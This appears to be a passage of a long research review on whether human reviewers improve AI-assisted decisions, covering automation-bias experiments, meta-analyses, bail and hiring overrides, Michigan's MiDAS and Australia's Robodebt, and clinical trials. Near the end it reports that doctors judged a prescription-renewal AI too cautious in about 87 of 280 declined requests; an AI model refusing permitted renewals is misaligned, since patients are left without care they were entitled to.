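Subject expertise helps in most of these studies. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Those with more professional experience, and those more confident in their unaided answers, relied less on the AI.

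It is less clear whether learning about AI helps. Qazi's physicians had all taken the AI course, and wrong advice still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether they would have done worse without the course. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did a target identification task, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than members of the public of similar age and education. Cadets study both warfare and AI, and the researchers say they cannot prove that the training made the difference.

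More time seems to help less than one might expect. Half of the images in Rosbach's experiment came with a time limit. Experts abandoned correct estimates for wrong AI ones no more often under the limit, but when they did, their final estimates were further from the truth than without it. In Beck's experiment, the time workers spent on the task had almost no raw correlation with their accuracy. After adjustment for other differences, slower workers missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures.

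How hard an output is to verify matters more. Beck's workers could find a wrong digit by comparing two numbers, but they had to understand the rules to find a breach. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports the same pattern in medicine, where people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify. The size of the error also matters. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29% of planted errors that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. The errors most likely to get through are therefore often small, and these do less harm where harm grows with the size of the error.

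In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, extra work after an objection seems to have made people less willing to object in general, without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to click "incorrect". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment as evidence that people correct an AI less when correcting takes extra effort. The workers who had to type corrections did reject fewer wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the two groups were equally accurate in the researchers' statistical model.

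Attitudes to AI had a similar effect. About 1,200 of the workers had answered a survey on AI and automation a week before the task. Those with a less favourable view missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that participants who accepted more of an AI's biased advice were more likely to trust AI in health care. But Beck's experiment favoured suspicion, because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. Sceptical workers might do worse than everyone else with an AI that is usually right.

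Distrusting a correct system can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

A bonus made no difference in Beck's experiment, where half of the workers could win £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%. That is a weak test of incentives, because the prize was small and most workers could expect not to win it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi et al.) has since tested a behavioural nudge on 72 physicians.

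### From planted errors to ordinary work

Researchers who plant errors know how many there are, so they can calculate the share that people catch. A hospital usually can't, because it can count the AI errors its doctors correct but not the ones they miss. Researchers can also give different people right or wrong advice on the same case, which makes it clear that the advice caused any difference in their answers. These experiments leave little doubt that wrong AI output can mislead professionals.

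These experiments are a poor guide to how often wrong AI advice misleads clinicians in routine practice. The advice was wrong in 30% of the scored cases in Dratsch's study and in half of the cases given to physicians in Qazi's error group. According to Sánchez, Dratsch's study shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but does not estimate the effect in routine screening.

Catch rates could well be lower at work than in experiments, since people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues quote a review that found more automation bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. On the other hand, people may take more care at work, where their mistakes can hurt someone. The Allegheny screeners, who dealt with real children, coped fairly well with wrong scores. But the radiologists in Evans's study missed more cancers in the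 clinic than in the laboratory, even though their mistakes in the clinic could hurt patients.

The choice of measure also makes a large difference. Rosbach and colleagues counted only cases in which an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's. They found a rate of about 7%, and earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%. These figures seem much milder than Dratsch's, but they leave out cases in which the expert was wrong both before and after seeing the advice.

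*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI's prediction. The errors were the AI's own and occurred in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). The pathologists reached the correct diagnosis in 26 of those 120, a catch rate of about 22%, nearly as low as that of Dratsch's least experienced readers. In 93 of the other 94, they gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI.

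But in 81 of those 93 readings, the pathologist's unaided diagnosis had been wrong too. The pathologists switched from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one only 12 times. Over the whole trial, they corrected a wrong diagnosis 477 times with the AI's help.

The cases the AI got wrong were also hard for people. Without the AI, the pathologists were right in about 83% of all readings, but in no more than a third of the ones the AI got wrong. A researcher who plants errors may well put them in cases that a competent reader would get right alone. Such experiments probably exaggerate how often AI leads experts to abandon a correct answer, and may also exaggerate how many of an AI's natural errors an expert can catch. Telling the pathologists to check the AI more carefully would probably not have corrected those 81 readings, because their own judgement of the slide was also wrong. They would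 have needed another test, or a colleague who knew something they didn't.

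## Does a person with the final say decide better than the AI alone?

A catch rate leaves out wrongful overrides, so it can't show by itself whether a reviewer is worth having. A more direct test compares scores on the same task for people working alone, the AI working alone, and people who decide after seeing the AI's output.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments from 2020 to June 2023 that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is similar to how required human review works.

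Some experiments counted correct answers, while others measured error or rated quality. To put them on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The researchers calculated 370 such effect sizes and averaged them:

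- Compared with people alone, people with AI did better (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 74% of people without it.
- Compared with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, people with AI did worse (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Both results can be true, because a person whose score rises from 70 to 80 with the AI's help still does worse than an AI that scores 90 alone. On average, the experiments found no synergy.

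The comparison with the better party is demanding because the researchers picked that party after seeing the results. An organisation has to know in advance whether its staff or its software is better at the job. According to MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro thinks many organisations struggle with this because they overestimate how well their existing arrangements work.

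### Knowing when to trust the AI

The averages combine cases with opposite results. The combination of person and AI beat either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks. People working with the AI did worse than the AI alone at detecting fake hotel reviews, but did better than either people or the AI alone at identifying birds.

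A rough calculation helps explain the difference. The person's final choice matters most when exactly one of the two, person or AI, would have been right alone. To do better than the AI, the person has to choose correctly in a larger share of these cases than the AI gets right alone. Doing better than people alone likewise requires beating the share that people get right without the AI. The last two columns below estimate these shares, assuming that the person's errors and the AI's are independent.

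| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI | Correct choices when only one was right | Needed to beat the better party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 60% | 69% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 86% | 61% |

In the hotel review task, people chose somewhat better than a coin flip, but they would have done better by always siding with the AI. In the bird task, they were good at telling when the AI was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer. This hypothesis fits the experiments on planted errors, in which experts usually resisted wrong advice better than novices did.

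The kind of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the pair did slightly better (g = 0.19), although that gain could be due to chance. A lawyer who edits an AI-written brief does both kinds of task, since improving the argument is creative work and judging whether a cited case exists is a choice between two options. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no detectable difference on average.

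Most of these experiments used older, non-generative AI, so they provide little evidence about what current models can do. They provide better evidence about how people use advice, and newer experiments show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update by the same research team, found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 effect sizes). For the 171 effect sizes that also had a score for the AI alone, the combination again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35).

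Results vary so widely between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), for example, people who worked with GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o did alone. They also improved on questions that GPT-4o could not solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers.

### Did the experiments give people a fair chance?

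People can't learn when to trust an AI if nobody tells them when it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis and found that only 10 had given any participants outcome feedback, meaning the correct answer after each case. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback.

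Berger and colleagues then estimated synergy separately for experiments with and without feedback, using a different statistical method from Vaccaro's:

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Estimated synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
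| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The clearest result is the loss when people saw explanations but got no feedback. An explanation can make wrong advice sound reasonable, and people who never learn the outcome cannot learn which explanations to trust. With feedback the estimate is positive, but it comes from only 24 effect sizes and the interval includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned who got feedback, so other differences between the studies might explain the result. Berger and colleagues adjusted for a dozen other study features and the direction of the results held, but they still call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

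Even if they are right, people also lack feedback in many jobs outside the laboratory. A radiologist may learn about a missed cancer years later, if at all, and a judge who keeps someone in jail never finds out whether that person would have returned to court. The experiments may underestimate what people could learn to do with an AI but still realistically represent many of the jobs in which people now review AI outputs.

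Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call a decision flawed only if a perfectly rational person could have worked out a better one from the same information. For example, someone who takes an umbrella because rain is forecast hasn't made a mistake if the day turns out dry.

In their imaginary experiment, people decide whether to book flights. An AI predicts whether each flight will be late, and participants lose money if they book a late flight or turn down a punctual one. The researchers tell them that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are late. The best strategy can depend on that missing number. If only 10% of flights are late, a person who ignores the AI and books every flight is right 90% of the time, more often than the AI. If half are late, the same person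 is right only half the time and would do much better by following the AI.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 published studies of AI-assisted decisions and found that their standard applied to 39. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision, and three of those did so only in some conditions. Many studies also paid participants a flat fee or rewarded them under a different rule from the one used to judge their decisions.

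This criticism weakens the claim that people use AI irrationally. It does less to weaken the finding that they often score lower than the AI alone, because that finding compares results and doesn't depend on a theory of rational behavior. A hospital needs that comparison to know whether its doctors improve on a tool's output, whatever the reason for any loss. But the remedy depends on the reason. Telling reviewers how reliable the AI is might help if they overrule good advice because they don't know, but it would do little if they already know and overrule it anyway.

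### When professionals overrule an algorithm

Employers and courts let people overrule algorithms in many real decisions, so economists can check how those decisions turned out. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, based on answers that had predicted success among earlier workers. Managers saw the rating but could hire anyone they liked.

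Turnover was a serious problem for these firms, where the median worker left after 99 days. Workers hired with the test stayed substantially longer. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. Across 445 managers, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when their applicants had similar ratings. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. In the firms that measured output per hour, the researchers found no sign that these managers had accepted shorter stays to get more productive workers.

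Hoffman and colleagues could see who applied and who started work, but not who turned down an offer. A manager whose green applicants all declined offers would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The managers also chose for themselves how often to make exceptions, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from an experiment that took discretion away from some managers at random.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who decide which defendants to release before trial. An algorithm predicts the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. Judges often disagree with its recommendations.

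A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even if the judge is good at predicting it. To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They also had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They could do this because the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so stricter and more lenient judges see similar defendants.

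The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with an algorithm that released the same share of people. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% could have done better by flipping a coin.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They had similar backgrounds and experience to their colleagues, except that fewer had worked in law enforcement. They overruled the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The main difference seems to be how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances when deciding on money bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events.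 After hearing a case in which a defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk people in unrelated cases.

These results look much worse for reviewers than those from Allegheny County, where child welfare screeners handled a faulty risk score fairly well. The choice of cases probably explains part of the difference. De-Arteaga and colleagues focused on cases in which the tool had made a mistake, so a willingness to overrule it counted mostly in the screeners' favour. Angelova and colleagues counted every override, including those of good recommendations.

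A court that lets every judge override the algorithm gets a few good overrides and many bad ones. Taking that power away from all of them would prevent the good overrides too. A court could try to let only its best judges override the algorithm, but it couldn't identify them by seniority or by how often they disagree with it. It would have to track what happened to the defendants each judge released and adjust for those the judge didn't release, as the researchers did.

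### Do human overseers make decisions fairer?

Lawmakers often require human oversight to prevent discrimination as well as mistakes. The EU's AI Act, for example, is meant to protect fundamental rights this way. But human overseers can be biased too. In a study of bail recommendations, the economist Albright found that some decision-makers followed lenient recommendations more often than others did, which widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

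The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Members of the public first did an arithmetic task, which stood in for a job, and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals then chose between pairs of these people as applicants, and were paid according to how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

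A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "generic" AI whose inputs included gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The rest got advice from a "fair" AI that used neither gender nor nationality. The researchers told participants which AI was advising them and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

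The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, but the two had different effects on their choices:

- **Gender:** Professionals without AI favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men.
- **Nationality:** Professionals without AI favoured Germans, and the fair AI did not reduce this. The generic AI also pushed choices against Italians.

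The overseers therefore failed to screen out discriminatory advice, even when warned. But they often didn't follow the AI. When it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. Because they often ignored its advice, they probably discriminated less than the generic AI would have alone. But they ignored the fair AI's advice just as often, so they did not seem to be picking out the biased recommendations.

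Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overruled the AI partly to suit their own preferences. The evidence is mixed, because those preferences influenced choices no more when participants had an AI than when they didn't. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

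People can defer to biased advice much more than this. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) describes research in which people followed biased recommendations in up to 90% of cases. It is hard to say which result is closer to what happens in a real hiring office, but neither gives much reason to expect an individual overseer to remove an AI's bias.

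Removing gender and nationality from the AI stopped it from using them directly but lowered its accuracy from about 92% to 85%. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends monitoring the results of AI-assisted decisions and showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Bias is often easier to find this way because many decisions together can show a pattern that may not be visible in a single rejection.

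### As the AI gets better

The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is for a person with the final say to improve on its decisions. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and an AI 73%, and their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, the AI is right about 40% of the time. If the AI's accuracy rises to 98%, it is right in about 92% of those cases. A person who was a useful check on the weaker AI would then have to choose correctly in more than 92% of those cases to improve on the stronger one.

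In an early trial, run in 2023, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 did alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians up to six written cases and an hour to work on them. The half who could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

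The trial didn't test why the doctors failed to benefit, and Sánchez points out that the proposed reasons, such as poor prompts or attachment to a first impression, remain hypotheses. The AI alone also had one advantage, because it used a prompt the researchers had refined, while the doctors wrote theirs as they went. The AI worked from tidy case summaries that clinicians had prepared. Goh and colleagues warn against treating the result as a case for diagnosis without physicians, who also have to interview patients and decide what information to collect.

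A better-designed process closed much of the gap between physicians and the AI alone. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 physicians used a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its assessment with theirs and discuss the differences. Physicians scored an average of 75% with ordinary resources, 82% if they consulted the AI after answering and 85% if they could use it from the start. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section, or 90% according to its abstract. The difference between the AI's score and the scores of physicians who used it could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that physicians made the AI's answers worse, but it gives no sign that they improved them either.

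*Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a medical conference report, describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure, but access to it did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its output too little weight. The lead researcher, Pranav Rajpurkar, proposed letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to clinicians.

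Some widely cited comparisons of people and AI don't test human review. The Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn (2025), in *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?*, reports a legal research test in which lawyers scored 69% and four AI tools scored between 74% and 78%. None of the lawyers was checking an AI's work, so the test can't show whether a lawyer's review would have made the AI's reports better or worse. Kahn also describes an advertising study in which AI edited people's work, rather than people reviewing the AI's. Ads made entirely by AI drew more clicks than ads made by people, while ads made by people and then edited by AI drew fewer.

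People may also lose much of a better AI's advantage. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, GPT-4o alone was far more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B alone, but the difference was much smaller when people worked with them. One possible reason is that people check a better AI less carefully. Dell'Acqua, like Lijo, predicts this from a formal model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*.

AI can be at least as good as the experts, as in a recent test in theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists, which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each.

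The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers as wrong. When the experts rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra was right in every such case. The expert was therefore wrong in most of the disagreements. An expert with the final say who trusted their own solution would have fixed one error but replaced several correct answers with wrong ones. At a 2% error rate, the catch rate must be more than 49 times the wrongful override rate under the break-even formula.

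The experts did better than that because they treated a disagreement as a reason to recheck both answers. This kind of review takes a lot of time because it needs a second solution to compare with the AI's, and few reviewers have a day to check a $3 answer. It also can't catch an error that the expert and the AI share, because their answers agree and nobody has a reason to recheck them.

Experts would have been more useful for checking the weaker models. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34 of the 50 problems and GLM 5.3 solved 21, and some of their mistakes would have been obvious to an expert. On one problem, both took formulas for a five-dimensional spacetime from a published paper and used them unchanged in four dimensions. Chandra and colleagues believe that feedback from a physicist could make even the weakest agent substantially more accurate.

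They also think physics still needs human experts, but mainly to decide which questions are worth asking and when to switch to an easier one. Their test didn't measure those decisions, which have no answer key. They base their view that current AI is poor at these decisions on their own experience and conversations with colleagues.

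## What happens to real outcomes when review is added or removed?

Most of the experiments described so far scored only people's answers. To learn about harm, researchers have to follow what happened to patients, benefit claimants or children. Two governments provide stark examples of removing review, because they took staff out of decisions that could ruin someone's finances. Several large trials also measured real outcomes, but most of them compared professionals working with and without an AI's help, and the professional stayed in charge in both cases. These trials can show whether the AI is useful, but not whether it would do more harm without a person.

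### Michigan's fraud accusations

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. In some cases the computer made the finding of fraud by itself. In others it flagged the case and referred it to an investigator. The agency later rechecked both kinds, so MiDAS is a rare system with error rates for decisions made with and without a person. The final counts, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), cover 62,784 cases in which people received a fraud penalty and did not appeal:

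| Who made the finding | Cases | Share the agency later reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the better-known error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier check of only some cases. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The accusations still did serious damage. The agency had to refund more than $20.8 million, and the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) describes a further $20 million settlement with people who sued.

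The gap between 85% and 44% may not be due to human review, because the agency did not pick cases for investigators at random. The counts also leave out anyone an investigator cleared, so they don't show what share of false accusations investigators caught. If 85% of the accusations in referred cases had also been false at first, investigators would have had to clear at least 62,000 false accusations to bring the share down to 44%. That is about as many as all the findings in the review. It seems more likely that the referred cases were stronger from the start.

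Even so, 44% is a very high error rate for accusations that an investigator has handled. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps explain it. By then the agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings in which staff had some involvement. In 72% of the reversals, the original mistake was averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. For example, someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the eight in which they truthfully reported no work.

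The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. Until then it was the agency's own method, so an investigator who followed it would have confirmed the computer's mistake. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reversed its decision after contacting the claimant and learning something new. An investigator could perhaps have done that the first time.

Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and staff must now review every accusation. In Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021), a lawyer said people still called him every day with problems like the old ones. That is one lawyer's impression, and it doesn't give an error rate for the new process.

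### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, relied on much the same arithmetic. It compared the income welfare recipients had reported with tax records, and spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. People with irregular work could therefore seem to owe money when they didn't. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that the scheme's use of income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about A$2,000 each, according to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023).

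Officials had fully automated existing procedures. They hoped to begin as many debt cases in a week as the department usually began in a year, according to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing. The commissioner called the removal of human intervention a "key factor" in the harm. A submission to a Senate inquiry, quoted on the law blog barnoldlaw (2022), said that employees could not override the automated process. As evidence, it gave the case of a woman with a brain injury whose debt recovery was supposed to be on hold.

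This is a before-and-after comparison in which several things changed at once. BTW Media notes that officials had used averaging before the automation, that the scheme began with manual cases, and that later versions involved more staff. The online version also made recipients find their own old pay records, and it could use the average if they didn't. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the government didn't stop relying solely on averaging until November 2019.

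A debt calculated by averaging income was unlawful even if a caseworker approved it. Getting payslips from the employer would have caught the error, but no department could do that for a year's worth of cases every week without far more staff. It is therefore hard to separate the harm caused by removing people from the harm caused by the faulty rule and the huge increase in cases.

### Trials that kept a person in charge

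Randomised trials avoid this tangle, because the groups differ only in what the researchers assigned. Four trials with real outcomes bear on human review:

| Setting | What the researchers varied | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, Sweden | Two radiologists, or AI with one or two radiologists | Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 1.76 per 1,000 women without AI, 1.55 with it |
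| Primary care, Kenya | Whether clinicians got AI alerts | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.0% without AI, 2.2% with it; no clear difference after adjustment |
| Child protection, Colorado | Whether social workers could see a risk score | Hospital admissions for injury | 21% fewer with the score |
| Bail hearings, Wisconsin | Whether the judge saw a risk score | Share of wrong decisions about bail | No detectable change |

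A person made the final decision in every group of every trial. Only the Swedish trial, MASAI, removed any human review. The other three tested the effect of AI assistance.

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the final results from 105,934 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers assigned each woman either to standard screening or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, using the AI cut the reading work by 44%, which implies that about 88% of the examinations had one reader instead of two.

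Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, are a standard sign of what screening missed. The trial recorded 82 with AI and 93 without. The rate ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the drop could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which was its goal. Screening with AI also found a larger share of cancers (80.5% against 73.8%) with the same rate of false alarms.

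Most women in the AI group therefore lost a second human check without any sign of harm. The trial can't separate the effect of losing that check from the benefit of the AI's marks. It also had no group without a radiologist, so it doesn't show whether the remaining reader was necessary. The AI may have made the Swedish radiologists worse at finding the cancers it missed, as in the British eye-tracking study, but if so, the extra cancers they found with its help made up for it.

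At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, the AI checks the clinician rather than the other way around. An LLM tool reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. If it detects a serious problem, it shows a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. But the difference in how patients felt afterward could be due to chance, with 3.8% of the AI group later saying they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others.

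A later trial at Penda measured patients' health more rigorously. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and analysed 9,347 of their patients. Treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group, but the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate favoured the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Both the unadjusted and adjusted differences could be due to chance.

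The written records were again better with the AI, and experts more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. Better records may not mean better treatment. For example, the researchers found no difference in how well clinicians prescribed antibiotics. Treatment failed for only about 2% of patients, so there was little harm to prevent. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI.

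Clinicians also often failed to act on good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92%. The software could make clinicians acknowledge a warning but not change the treatment, and they fully followed the advice in only about 20% of the alerts. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72%.

### When the reviewer knows something the algorithm doesn't

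The Colorado trial has the best evidence that people using an algorithm can prevent harm. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 children reported to a county's child protection agency. Teams of social workers decided which reports to investigate. For randomly chosen families, they could see a score like Allegheny County's, which predicted each child's risk of going into foster care.

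The agency investigated about the same share of children with and without the score, but children in the score group had fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower in that group (p = 0.046), just within the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

The social workers investigated no more of the high-scoring children than before, so they weren't simply following the score, but they got better at picking out those in danger. The score summarised a family's history and did not use the new allegation, which the team had just heard. Notes from the meetings suggest that teams with the score talked more about recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any number would have reminded people to consider the family's history.

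State law did not let Grimon and Mills test the algorithm alone, so they estimated how it would have done if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Their method favoured the algorithm. For example, they assumed that no harm resulted when the algorithm would have skipped a child whom social workers investigated. Even so, children did slightly better when social workers made the decisions using the score than they would have under the algorithm alone, although that difference could be chance. The algorithm alone would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children. Grimon and Mills conclude that people using the algorithm would outperform automation. This is plausible, but their evidence for it is weaker than their evidence that the score helped.

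The Wisconsin trial took place in Dane County, where a judge decides whether to release people after an arrest or require cash bail. In randomly chosen cases, the judge saw a risk score and a recommendation based on the person's age and criminal history. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) counted a decision as wrong if the judge required bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released, or released someone who didn't. The judge agreed with the recommendation about six percentage points more often when shown it, but made no fewer wrong decisions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of similar research, also finds at most modest effects on judges' decisions.

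No group had its bail set by the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results it could have produced. They could only calculate a range because nobody knows how people who had to pay bail would have behaved without that requirement. They found that the score alone would have made more wrong decisions than the judge about who would miss court or commit a violent crime. It was also harsher. In the cases that the judge decided without seeing the score, it recommended bail 36.5% of the time, while the judge required bail 25.2% of the time.

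This seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues, who found that most judges did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it. But that study compared judges and the algorithm at the same release rate, whereas the Wisconsin researchers tested the recommendations as issued, with a severe cut-off. A more lenient judge can improve on recommendations that are too harsh without being better at predicting who will reoffend. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also suggested that the recommendations may be too severe. If so, a milder cut-off might have prevented many of the same errors without a judge. The trial also covered only one judge.

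### Removing the doctor in stages

Utah is trying to remove human review step by step. Under a January 2026 agreement with the state, an AI system from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs. It may not renew controlled substances or change a treatment. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes three phases. In the first, a doctor must authorise every renewal. In the second, the company will check 10% of cases, and in the third, a random sample. Seven months after it began, the pilot was still in its first phase.

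The company's figures for the first five months work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

- The AI recommended renewal for 720. The first doctor agreed with about 655 of these and asked for more information on the other 65 or so. After a second doctor had looked at those, there were about 22 that neither doctor found appropriate on the information the AI had collected.
- The AI declined to renew the other 280. Doctors thought it was too cautious in about 87 of them.

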